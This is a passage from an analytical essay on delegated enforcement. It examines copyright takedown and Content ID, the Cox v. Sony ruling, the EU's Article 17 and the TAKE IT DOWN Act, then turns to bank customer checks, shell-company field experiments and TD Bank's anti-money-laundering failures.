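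Fiala and Husovec, in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, studied these incentives in a laboratory. In their starting condition, providers removed too much and creators tended not to dispute the decisions, as researchers had seen outside the laboratory. They then tested alternative dispute resolution, which lets creators challenge a removal without going to court. With it, providers made fewer mistakes and creators ended up better off overall.

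The experiment suggests that incentives cause a good part of over-removal and that a change in procedure can reduce it. It is less clear how well the remedy would work for copyright, because experimenters can decide in advance which content is lawful, whereas fair use takes a lot of work to judge. In a case about copying at Georgia State University, the judge took 213 pages to analyze 48 uses. An outside body reviewing thousands of removals would have to work much faster and would make mistakes. It might still help if the prospect of a challenge made providers look more carefully before removing anything.

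### Does it reduce piracy?

Google's search service received fewer than 100 takedown requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to Karaganis and Urban. By June 2021 the running total had passed 5 billion. These numbers reflect copyright owners' effort but are a poor measure of how much piracy remains. Karaganis and Urban compare the process to whack-a-mole. Removing a search result leaves the file where it was, and anyone whose upload is removed can post it again at a new address.

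The number of notices can also change for reasons unrelated to piracy. Annual notices to one internet provider fell from 1 million to about 100,000 after several providers made a private agreement with copyright owners on how to warn and penalize repeat infringers. That provider's customers may have copied less, or the copyright owners may have stopped sending notices. MarkMonitor, a large enforcement agent, sent more than 57,000 requests that could not have had any effect because they pointed to file-sharing sites that had already shut down.

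Copyright owners claim only that search takedowns make pirated copies a bit harder to find. That is plausible, and the effect could extend beyond the removed links, because Google lowers the ranking of sites that attract many valid notices. But anyone who knows a pirate site's address can skip the search engine, so Google doesn't meet Kraakman's condition that a gatekeeper be able to reliably stop the misconduct. A video site has more control, at least over the copies on its own servers.

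Direct evidence of the effect on piracy is hard to find. Erickson and Kretschmer sorted the studies they reviewed into five subjects, none of which is that effect: the volume of notices, their accuracy, over-enforcement, due process, and the balance between innovation and costs. When they conclude that copyright owners have made effective use of the procedure, they mean that owners use it on a large scale. Owners who keep paying agents to send notices presumably think the notices have some value, though they can overestimate what the agents achieve. A better test would compare sales or illegal downloads of similar works with and without takedowns.

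Counting the copies that remain online wouldn't show whether takedown removes the right material either, because owners don't always want copies removed. Heald's 2015 study, as described by Erickson and Kretschmer, found that 77% of a set of older songs still under copyright were on YouTube, which suggests that owners often leave old works up once somebody else has uploaded them.

### A 48-hour deadline for intimate images

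The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 applies notice and takedown to intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. Platforms must remove such an image, and copies of it, within 48 hours of a request, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a reprint of the Federal Trade Commission's advice to victims. The duty also covers deepfakes, which are realistic fakes now often made with AI.

Copyright law had served these victims badly because the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it. As the U.S. Copyright Office points out, people generally can't send a copyright notice about a picture somebody else took of them. The new law lets them complain because they are in the picture. It is also a direct mandate, whereas section 512 only offers a safe harbor.

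The Act keeps some of section 512's formalities. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, for example, requires a signature, the location of the image, contact details and a good-faith statement that the person shown didn't consent. But the Act has no counter-notice procedure, no requirement to swear to anything under penalty of perjury, and no special penalty for knowingly false requests. Like section 512, it protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith.

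There is a good case for leaving out the counter-notice. Under section 512's timetable, a victim would have to sue the poster, possibly an abusive former partner, within about two weeks to keep the image offline. The harm also grows quickly as an image spreads, while a mistaken removal usually does less damage, so platforms should probably act on weaker evidence than they would need for a copyright claim against a guitar lesson. But a platform can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. Some requests will target lawful pornography or newsworthy images, 48 hours leaves little time to investigate, and the Act gives the poster no procedure for getting the image restored.

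Platforms had to comply from May 2026. Newsroom America reported that by May 20 the FTC, which enforces the duty, had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to a dedicated website if a platform misses the deadline. Neither step produced figures on how many images platforms had removed or how many requests were false. The website will also give the FTC one-sided information, because it collects complaints about images that stayed up but not about lawful ones that platforms took down.

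## What happens when the legal threat behind the duty changes?

Copyright law has recently moved in opposite directions in America and Europe. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court removed most of the legal threat that had pushed internet providers to act against subscribers who pirate music. The European Union had already made large video sites liable for what their users upload. In principle, the two changes should show how much enforcement depends on the penalty behind it, but so far people have argued about their effects more than they have measured them.

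### How Cox handled repeat infringers

An internet provider such as Cox can't take down a pirated song, because the file is on a subscriber's computer and Cox only carries the traffic. Its main sanction is to cut off the subscriber's connection. To keep its safe harbor, Cox must have "reasonably implemented" a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", according to the statute as quoted in Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin*. The statute doesn't define these phrases, so Cox had to decide how many accusations should lead to termination.

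The 163,148 notices came from MarkMonitor, the enforcement agent. The appeals court, as quoted by Goldman, described how Cox reduced their effect. Cox capped the number of notices it would accept from the record industry's trade association, eventually at 600 a day. It did nothing about the first complaint against each subscriber, and it limited how many accounts it suspended per day. When it reinstated a subscriber it had terminated, it restarted the count of strikes.

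Some of these rules are defensible on their own, since a whole household may share one connection, but together they meant that hardly anyone reached the end of the process. There were 32 terminations, or one for every 5,100 notices, though many of the notices may have concerned the same people.

In 2018, in a case brought by the music company BMG, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Cox had lost its safe harbor because it hadn't reasonably implemented its policy. Cox then paid what BMG called a "substantial settlement", according to *Fourth Circuit Opens Door to Future ISP Defenses*. Sony and other music companies sued soon afterwards. A jury found Cox liable for the infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 per work. If the jury hadn't found the infringement willful, the maximum would have been $30,000 per work, or about $300 million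 in all.

The jury had found Cox liable on two grounds, and in 2024 the Fourth Circuit rejected one of them, vicarious liability. That ground requires a direct profit from the infringement, and Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did online. This reading of the doctrine is sensible, but it leaves out the fees Cox lost whenever it cut off an infringing subscriber. The court set aside the $1 billion award but upheld the other ground, contributory infringement, because Cox had kept selling internet access to people it knew would use it to infringe.

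### A test based on intent

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox on contributory infringement too. A provider is now contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", according to the opinion quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways.

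One way is to show inducement, meaning that the provider actively encouraged people to infringe. Grokster, a distributor of file-sharing software, lost in the Supreme Court in 2005 partly because it had marketed its product to Napster users. The other is to show that the provider tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. In 1984 the Court found that video recorders did have such a use, because people recorded television programs to watch later. Cox hadn't promoted piracy, and internet access has lawful uses.

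Knowing about copying is therefore no longer enough to make a provider liable. Under the old rule, a provider that kept serving a subscriber after 100 notices faced much more legal risk than one that had received none. Now neither is liable for contributory infringement unless it encouraged the copying or built its service for it.

This is why firms can lose their incentive to comply with a safe harbor's conditions even if its text stays the same. Suppose a provider spends $6 million a year on handling notices and replacing the subscribers it cuts off. If giving up the safe harbor would expose it to a 5% yearly chance of a $1 billion verdict, the protection is worth $50 million a year and the provider should keep paying for it. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the protection is worth only $1 million a year, and the provider would save a net $5 million a year by dropping the program.

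The threat has probably fallen less for sites that host material than for internet providers like Cox. The Supreme Court declined to review vicarious liability, and a video site that sells advertising alongside pirated clips may profit from them more directly than Cox did from its subscribers' downloads. Still, the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make suits harder to win against online marketplaces, social networks and AI companies whose users infringe.

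### Justice Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone further than necessary. In her view, the Court's earlier decisions had left room for other kinds of liability, such as aiding and abetting, which makes a person liable for intentionally helping a wrongdoer. She wrote that the majority had ruled out these other kinds of liability "without any meaningful explanation".

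She also warned that internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability" (liability for somebody else's infringement), and so have little reason to keep complying with the conditions of the safe harbor. The majority answered that the safe harbors are only a defense. That may well be right as a reading of the statute, but it doesn't address her point about incentives. Congress wrote a termination requirement into the safe harbor in 1998, presumably because it expected providers to want the protection.

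It is less clear how much her own rule would have achieved. She agreed that Cox did not intend to help its subscribers infringe, even though it had received many notices and terminated few subscribers. If that record didn't show intent, few ordinary providers would have had much to fear from a claim of aiding and abetting. Uncertainty about liability might still have kept them cautious, but cautious providers would also have disconnected some innocent households.

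### What followed the ruling

Copyright owners quickly gave up most of their other cases. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling* (2026), the record labels asked on April 22 to dismiss lawsuits seeking $2.6 billion from Verizon and $1.6 billion from Optimum, formerly Altice. The labels can't file those claims again. They had accused Verizon of ignoring hundreds of thousands of notices, including more than 100 each about more than 500 subscribers, according to TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon*. Ignoring that many notices would have been powerful evidence against Verizon before the Cox ruling.

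The Supreme Court also sent back a case in which a jury had awarded the labels $46.8 million against another provider, Grande. The labels have since offered to drop the case, although Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away* describes a continuing fight over about $4 million in bond costs. Film companies dropped similar suits against the providers RCN and WideOpenWest. RCN still faces a suit the labels filed in 2019, which it says is the last of its kind, according to Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*.

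On May 12, Shira Perlmutter, head of the U.S. Copyright Office, told a Senate subcommittee that the ruling had left "a bit of a hole in the law". *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (Donaldson, 2026) summarizes the remedies under discussion. Congress could write contributory infringement into the statute, or it could provide for no-fault injunctions, in which a court orders a provider to act without finding that it did anything wrong.

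Bills in both chambers would let courts order providers to block foreign piracy sites, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*. Under such a direct mandate, the provider wouldn't have to guess which subscribers are guilty or how many strikes a judge would consider reasonable. But blocking sites would do less about the conduct in Cox, where subscribers swapped files directly with one another.

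IPWatchdog's opinion piece *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* takes the providers' side and denies that there is a legal gap to fill. It argues that providers still want to work with copyright owners and that their reasons are "unchanged", but it gives no figures. The claim is hard to accept in full, since Verizon and Optimum alone had just escaped demands for $4.2 billion. The piece is more persuasive when it says that copyright owners were suing providers that did cooperate. If cooperating didn't protect a provider from lawsuits, the old threat gave it less reason to cooperate than the size of the claims suggests.

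Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* quotes a copyright lawyer who doesn't expect "a material shift" in enforcement either. She points out that the Court described Cox's enforcement efforts in detail, which suggests to her that a platform's response to notices still matters. She is predicting how judges will read the opinion, and firms may read it differently.

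There appear to be no published data on whether notices, suspensions or terminations have fallen since the ruling. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use its oversight powers to find out whether providers have stopped complying.

The total numbers of notices and terminations could mislead. Copyright owners used notices partly to prove that a provider knew about an infringer, so they now have less reason to pay for them, and the number of notices could fall even if providers cooperated as much as before. Terminations might barely change, because Cox made so few during the period covered by the lawsuit that the number had little room to fall. It would be more useful to compare the share of subscribers named in notices that a provider warned or suspended before March 2026 with the share it warns or suspends now.

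### Europe makes platforms liable for uploads

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive increased the legal threat to platforms that store and promote large amounts of material uploaded by their users. A video site that gives the public access to a user's upload is itself treated as using the copyrighted work and needs permission. The site is liable for its own conduct, so the American argument about when to blame one party for another's infringement doesn't arise. In these cases, Article 17 also removes the general safe harbor that European law gives to hosts.

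A platform without permission escapes liability only if it has made its best efforts to get a license and to keep out particular works that copyright owners have told it about. It must also remove infringing copies quickly after a notice, then try to stop them from coming back. Young companies with small revenues have lighter duties.

A large platform can't have people check every upload against a list of protected works, so in practice it needs an automatic filter to meet the second condition. Yet Article 17 says these measures must not block lawful uploads, including quotations, reviews and parodies, and that it creates no general duty to monitor. Users must be able to complain about a removal and have a person review it.

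Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the filtering requirements as a threat to free expression. The court upheld them in April 2022, in *Poland v. Parliament*. It accepted that large platforms would have to filter uploads and that filtering restricts expression, but found the restriction justified because of the safeguards for users. It also ruled out filters that can't adequately tell lawful material from unlawful material, and said platforms don't have to block an upload if they would need to assess its legality independently.

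This seems to limit automatic blocking to fairly clear cases, such as a complete copy of a new film. A guitar lesson that quotes 20 seconds of a song should normally stay up until a person has reviewed it. But a filter measures how closely two recordings match, and lawful quotations and pirated copies are both likely to match closely.

Platforms still have more reason to block material than to leave it up, as they do under notice and takedown, because a user whose parody disappears can usually do little more than fill in a complaint form. Some over-enforcement is therefore likely despite the court's limits, but there is little direct evidence of how blocking has changed. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) states in passing, without new measurements, that recognition systems in the United States and the EU have gone from missing infringements to blocking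 too much as platforms try to avoid lawsuits. If the same shift happened in the United States, which has no equivalent of Article 17, the directive can't fully explain it.

A stronger test would compare the removal of similar videos in EU countries that had adopted Article 17 and countries that hadn't yet. This is possible because countries adopted it at different times, several of them well after the June 2021 deadline. The comparison would still miss any effect on platforms that applied one filter everywhere.

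### Content ID, where enforcement pays

The largest such filter, YouTube's Content ID, is older than Article 17. Copyright owners supply copies of their works, and the system compares each new upload with those copies. When it finds a match, it automatically makes a claim on the video. The owner can have the video blocked, or leave it up and collect the advertising revenue.

American law didn't require Content ID. In the media company Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube, a federal judge ruled in 2013 that the volume of infringing clips didn't deprive the site of its safe harbor. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) presents Content ID as YouTube's choice to go beyond relying on the law. YouTube was under some legal pressure when it introduced the system in 2007, the year Viacom sued, but money better explains why the system has grown so large.

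Copyright owners chose to collect revenue on more than 90% of Content ID claims in 2025, and they had earned over $12 billion through the system by the end of 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. A platform that deletes a popular video loses the viewers who came for it, but if the owner takes the revenue instead, YouTube keeps both the video and its viewers. This removes much of the conflict of interest that made Cox so reluctant to act.

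Mistakes hurt the uploader. A false takedown notice usually earns its sender nothing, but a false Content ID claim can bring in advertising money until somebody objects. The system therefore reduces the deletion of lawful videos but creates an opportunity for another kind of over-enforcement, in which the wrong person gets paid for a video.

YouTube's figures for 2025, as TorrentFreak reports them, look reassuring at first:

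| Measure | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368, up 14% on 2024 |
| Copyright owners using the system | 4,454 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608, or 0.51% |
| Disputes resolved in the uploader's favor | 67.42% |
| Appeals that uploaders won after a rejected dispute | 75% |
| Claims still contested at the final stage, where the owner must sue | 10,698, of which fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit |

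Uploaders thus won about 8.7 million disputes, or 0.35% of all claims. If everyone with a good case objected, the system's error rate would be roughly 0.35%. But the figures would be almost the same if 5% of claims were wrong and only one in fourteen of the affected uploaders objected, so we can't infer the error rate from the dispute rate alone.

Uploaders have much the same reasons not to dispute a claim as they do not to file a counter-notice, and here the claimant also gets the first decision on any dispute. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant can respond by demanding that YouTube remove the video. An uploader who would lose only some advertising money by accepting the claim may therefore lose the video by disputing it, and a creator whose videos are repeatedly removed can lose the whole channel. The digital rights group EFF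 interviewed three long-time video creators, all of whom believed they had no choice but to be on YouTube.

People object more often when they have more at stake. Uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that copyright owners requested through YouTube's ordinary web form, almost twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. Part of the gap is explained by inaccurate requests, since YouTube's reviewers thought that more than 6% of web form requests were probably false claims of copyright ownership. But losing a video is also much worse than losing a share of its revenue. Uploaders sent about 267,000 of these counter-notices, which suggests that users of a very large site may object far more often than the services Urban and colleagues interviewed a decade earlier had seen.

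The reversals are no better as a measure of errors. YouTube counts a dispute as resolved for the uploader when the claimant drops the claim or doesn't answer within 30 days, so the reversals will include both claims that owners conceded were mistaken and claims they didn't think were worth pursuing over a small video.

Testing the system directly avoids these problems. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The researchers chose the test videos, and ordinary uploads are a different mix, so we can't conclude that 45% of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims are false.

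Bechtold and colleagues found that the matching technology was advanced, and blamed the false claims on copyright trolls, who use the system to claim material they have no right to. The system also did not account for differences in copyright protection between countries, which is a problem because YouTube has to respect Europe's exceptions as well as America's. It protected major record labels better than independent ones, mainly, they think, because of YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID. In 2025 only 7,626 copyright owners had access to it, while 295,531 sent removal requests through the web form.

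## Do banks find out who their customers are?

A bank has to find out who its customers are before it serves them and then watch what they do with their accounts, whereas a video site can wait for a complaint. Criminals make both tasks harder by banking in the name of a company, which costs as little as a few hundred dollars to set up in dozens of countries.

### Opening one account

Suppose a furniture importer applies for an account at an American bank. The bank asks for proof that the company exists, such as its certificate of incorporation. It also has to identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it. American banks generally have to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a company, directly or indirectly, and one person who runs it. If Ana owns 40% of the importer and Ben's holding company owns the other 60%, the bank would generally have to identify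 them both, even though Ben's name may appear nowhere in the importer's own documents.

The bank verifies Ana's and Ben's identities by checking their details against passports, driver's licenses or databases. It also compares their names with government sanctions lists. If Ben's name matches, somebody has to work out whether he is the sanctioned person or just shares that person's name.

Next, the bank gives the account a risk rating, based on things like the countries involved, the line of business and the expected use of cash. An importer that pays a few Danish suppliers by bank transfer should get routine treatment. If the importer expects large cash deposits, or money from a country known for corruption, the bank should ask more questions and may refuse the account. Regulators call this the risk-based approach.

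Once the account is open, the bank monitors it. At a large bank, software checks transactions against rules called scenarios, as the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024) explains. One scenario might flag repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, because banks must report cash transactions above that amount. A match produces an alert. An analyst reviews it and decides whether to investigate further or file a suspicious activity report. Ana's answers at the start matter too, since $2 million a month looks odd only if the bank knows she expected $50,000.

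The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 at first required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. It now also requires each bank to have internal controls against money laundering, an officer responsible for them, staff training, independent testing and continuing checks on customers. The Patriot Act of 2001 required banks to verify new customers' identities, and a Treasury rule adopted in 2016 extended the checks to the owners of corporate customers.

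The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments, sets international standards against money laundering, and more than 180 countries have committed to them. One standard requires that authorities be able to get "adequate, accurate and timely information" on who owns and controls a company. Governments mostly rely on private firms to collect this information.

### Buying an anonymous company

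Many of those firms aren't banks. Corporate service providers set up companies for clients and file the paperwork. Much of their business is selling shell companies, which have no staff or products and exist mainly as legal identities. Most are lawful, but one with no traceable owner is very useful to a money launderer.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easy it is to get an anonymous shell company. They posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms that set up companies, in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company and confidentiality, and nearly all asked which identity documents the firm would need. The researchers assigned the emails to firms at random, so differences in the replies should reflect differences in the emails.

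In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. In another, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and advised on government purchasing. In a third, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a combination that is a warning sign of terrorist financing under international guidelines.

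In 48% of their replies, the providers didn't ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID. In 22% of replies, they asked for no identification at all. One provider told a consultant with the terrorism profile that it could form the company anonymously "for an extra $25."

The table gives the results for the international sample, which included only a few American firms, as shares of all emails sent.

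| Response | Low-risk consultant | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Asked for certified photo ID | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| Asked for weaker ID | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Asked for no ID | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |

The terrorism profile made an anonymous company harder to get, while the corruption profile made almost no difference. Providers were less likely to ask the corruption-risk consultant for certified ID than the low-risk one. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) called this alarming in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, but most of the drop comes from providers not replying. Among those that did reply, 33% asked the corruption-risk consultant for certified ID and 34% asked the low-risk one. The warning signs discouraged some providers from replying,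 but those that replied were no stricter, though under the rules they should have been.

It is hard to tell why a firm didn't reply. The researchers later sent a harmless question to the firms that had never replied, and 91% of those in the international sample ignored that too, so most of them evidently don't answer such emails, whoever sends them. But the two risky profiles went unanswered more often, by 9 and 13 percentage points, probably because some firms screened out these customers by not replying.

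### Why tax havens did better

Findley and colleagues also calculated how many providers a customer would have to approach, on average, to get an offer of an anonymous company. The number was about 25 in tax havens, 12 in other developing countries and only 8 in rich countries. No provider in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. In a separate American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied did not ask for identification, and only 10 of 1,722 asked for notarized documents.

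Providers in poorer countries did better than those in rich ones, so cost doesn't explain the pattern. Regulation explains some of it. The United States didn't license these providers at the time, while foreign governments had pressed tax havens to tighten their laws. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the results with a database of financial laws and found that providers in places with stricter laws asked for identification more often. But the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation, and American providers did much worse than expected given American law.

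The threat of punishment seems to matter more than knowledge of the rules. Emails citing the FATF's requirements, even those that mentioned penalties, did not significantly change how many providers offered anonymity. The share of American firms offering an anonymous company fell from 11.1% to 7.6% when emails mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforces disclosure. American firms know that the tax agency can punish them, whereas the FATF has no direct power over them.

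The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new rules on company ownership. This time, 10% of emails led to an offer with no identification, up from 8.7%, and providers asked for any kind of ID less often. The second round used a different list of providers, so we can't safely conclude that identity checks got worse, but the results make it hard to argue that they improved.

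### The same test on banks

Banks ought to do better than company sellers, because regulators inspect them and sometimes fine them billions of dollars. In a later experiment, described in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed roughly 5,000 banks around the world asking to open corporate accounts. Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, so this time they set up a dozen real companies and told the truth about them, though they didn't mention that the emails were part of a study.

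The researchers signaled risk mainly through the company's home country. Australia and New Zealand were the baseline, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested corruption, and Pakistan suggested terrorist financing. Some emails also said that the owner wouldn't reveal his identity. To vary the reward, the researchers mentioned past business worth more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. Before publishing, they asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to react strongly to risk.

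The banks answered 22.7% of 15,563 emails. They were somewhat less likely to reply to the Pakistani applicants and the secretive owner, and more likely to refuse them. But they seemed to simply accept or reject customers, and rarely asked risky ones for more proof. The amount of money on offer made no significant difference.

The 2021 working paper calls banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". The same researchers later describe them as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects, in *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, the summary published with the final data. The milder description is probably fairer, since the banks did react to the most obvious warnings.

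Banks were also a little more sensitive to risk than the company sellers whom the researchers asked for bank accounts in the same study. The two experiments differ more clearly on money. In *Global Shell Games*, offering to pay extra for confidentiality cut the share of emails that led to a request for certified ID from 18.9% to 14.2%, whereas the size of the customer's business didn't affect how banks responded. These incentives aren't quite the same, though, because a company with a large turnover may bring in higher fees but isn't offering to pay the bank to break a rule.

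*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) suggests that banks follow routines rather than weigh profit against expected penalties. If they weighed the two, as in the earlier screening formula, they should have reacted to both risk and reward. A bank gives its staff a checklist so that they treat every applicant alike, which leaves little room for the judgment that the risk-based approach requires. The FATF's president complained in 2021 that most firms take a "tick-box approach".

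The emails tested only the first contact. A bank may send everyone the same list of documents and look harder at the risky applicants later, and the experiment would miss this. But when the British regulator surveyed banks in 2011, more than half had failed to carry out the extra checks required for high-risk customers. Some excused a lapse by saying the customer was "from a respectable family".

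### TD Bank's flat budget

Routine explains only part of what banks do, because somebody decides how much to spend on the routine. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and violate the Bank Secrecy Act. For years its executives had enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets weren't supposed to grow from year to year, even though the bank's profits and risks were growing.

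The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces the Bank Secrecy Act. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), TD knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers" on fighting money laundering. The global head of that work and the officer responsible for following the Act both listed staying within the flat budget as an "accomplishment" in their annual self-assessments. The two people with most reason to ask for money were therefore taking credit for not needing it. In 2016 the head of the investigations unit reported that it was short of more than a dozen employees, but recommended waiting before hiring any. (TD neither admitted nor denied the parts of FinCEN's account that go beyond its guilty pleas.)

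The budget also determined what the software monitored. TD added no new scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, even when it introduced new products such as the payment service Zelle. The system did not monitor domestic ACH transfers, the electronic payments Americans use for wages and bills, or most checks. As a result, about $18.3 trillion in transactions, 92% of the total volume, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

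That $18.3 trillion shows how little TD checked, but most of it was surely lawful, so it doesn't measure how much crime TD missed. FinCEN says TD willfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. That is a minimum, because TD also had to hire a consultant to search its old records for more.

Employees could have spotted some of the missed activity without software. Da Ying Sze moved more than $470 million through TD, sometimes depositing over $1 million in cash in a day into accounts that other people had opened. He gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. TD filed the required reports on his cash deposits, but more than 500 of those reports did not name him as the depositor.

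Another group opened accounts for at least five shell companies supposedly in the jewelry business. TD knew from its identity checks that the companies were connected, because the same people had signed for them. But it reported nothing until law enforcement contacted it 13 months later, by which time nearly $120 million had passed through the accounts. TD also let more than $5 billion move through accounts after it had decided to close them.

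### Eleven years of warnings

Supervisors had known about TD's problems since at least 2013. That year FinCEN and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined the bank $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million in suspicious transactions linked to a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme. The OCC told TD that it needed procedures to keep its monitoring up to date. Over the next eleven years the two agencies, outside consultants and TD's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring.

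The authorities found the weakness early but took over a decade to impose a penalty that matched it, so until then being caught had cost the bank little.

The 2024 penalties were much larger. TD agreed to pay the Justice Department $1.89 billion, FinCEN $1.3 billion and the OCC $450 million. Because the agencies credited some of these payments against each other, the combined total was $3.1 billion (Fortune, 2024). Separate monitors were to oversee the bank, one for three years under its plea agreement and the other for four years under its agreement with FinCEN.

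The OCC also barred TD's American banks from holding more assets than they had on September 30, 2024 (OCC, *Fact Sheet*, 2024). If they missed the deadline for repairs, the OCC could make them shrink by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year of delay. They had about $367 billion in assets, so 7% was roughly $26 billion. TD also needed the OCC's agreement to open branches, and its board had to justify the bank's spending on the repairs before paying dividends.

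Once a bank has paid a fine, it again saves money by spending less on compliance, but under a cap it loses more business each month it delays fixing its compliance. The cap also limits profitable growth, which TD's executives had been protecting with the flat budget.

### Do large fines change conduct?

TD's first fine, of $37.5 million, didn't change much. It was about six days of the bank's 2023 profit. The second round of enforcement had some effect even before the penalties, since TD nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, while it was under investigation. More staff should help with a backlog of alerts, but headcount doesn't show whether the bank now catches more money laundering.

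Even a $3.1 billion penalty may not deter a bank that expects to escape it. Suppose a bank saves $200 million a year by underspending on compliance. After ten years it has saved $2 billion, so it should expect to lose money overall only if the chance of being penalized is above about 65%. By then, the managers who made the savings may also have collected their bonuses and left.

Wider evidence is limited. Bangor University's *Stricter oversight needed as financial misconduct drives risk-taking in banking* (2025) describes a study of nearly 1,000 listed American banks from 1998 to 2023, which found that banks facing sanctions for misconduct tended to adopt riskier business practices. This is some evidence against the idea that punishment makes banks cautious, but it doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because risk-seeking banks are probably more likely to break rules in the first place. The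 study also concerns risk-taking in general, and a bank could make riskier loans while checking its customers more carefully.

The Justice Department's unit for prosecuting banks has imposed more than $25 billion in penalties since 2010, and cases like TD's still occur. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the penalties. To help find out, regulators could order searches of old records, like those they order after a settlement, at banks they fined years earlier and at banks they have never fined. They could then compare how much each group had missed.

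### When nobody can verify the owner

A well-funded bank with honest staff can still fail to find out who its customer is. Suppose Ben, the furniture importer's majority owner, is under sanctions. He transfers his holding company to a friend, Carl, who privately agrees to follow Ben's instructions. The importer now tells the bank that its owners are Ana and Carl. Carl's passport is genuine, and he is not on any sanctions list, so he passes every check.

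The bank has verified Carl's identity, but it has no practical way to verify that he is the real owner. A share certificate proves that he holds the shares, but no document can prove that he hasn't privately agreed to hold them for someone else. American rules generally let a bank rely on what the company says about its ownership unless the bank has reason to doubt it. Ben could also divide his stake among several friends, each with less than 25%, so that the bank needn't identify any of them as owners.

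Stand-ins like Carl are easy to hire. Many corporate service providers supply professional nominees, and one person may act as a director for hundreds of companies without knowing what the companies do. When banks in the experiment replied asking for identification, about a third of the time they didn't say it had to be the owner's, so the passport of whoever sent the email might have been enough.

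Public registers of beneficial owners are meant to let a bank check the importer's story against an official record, but the registers that Britain and the EU were promoting didn't require proof, as Findley, Gullo and colleagues pointed out in 2022. The British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". In November 2025 Britain began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identities. This should remove invented people, but not Carl, who is a real person and would pass the check.

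The United States has largely retreated from its register of company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, and reporting began in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. The exemption covers shell companies formed in Delaware, a state whose providers were among the worst in *Global Shell Games*.

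The EU has kept its registers but restricted who can see them. In November 2022 its Court of Justice struck down general public access as too great an intrusion on owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering, and requires the authorities that run the registers to check the information in them. Member states have until July 2027 to put most of it into national law.

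Banks in the EU can consult the registers, and they must report any differences between an entry and what they know about a customer. This can expose careless or outdated entries, but it won't expose Ben if the importer has named Carl to both the register and the bank.

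## Do banks' reports catch criminals, and who loses an account?

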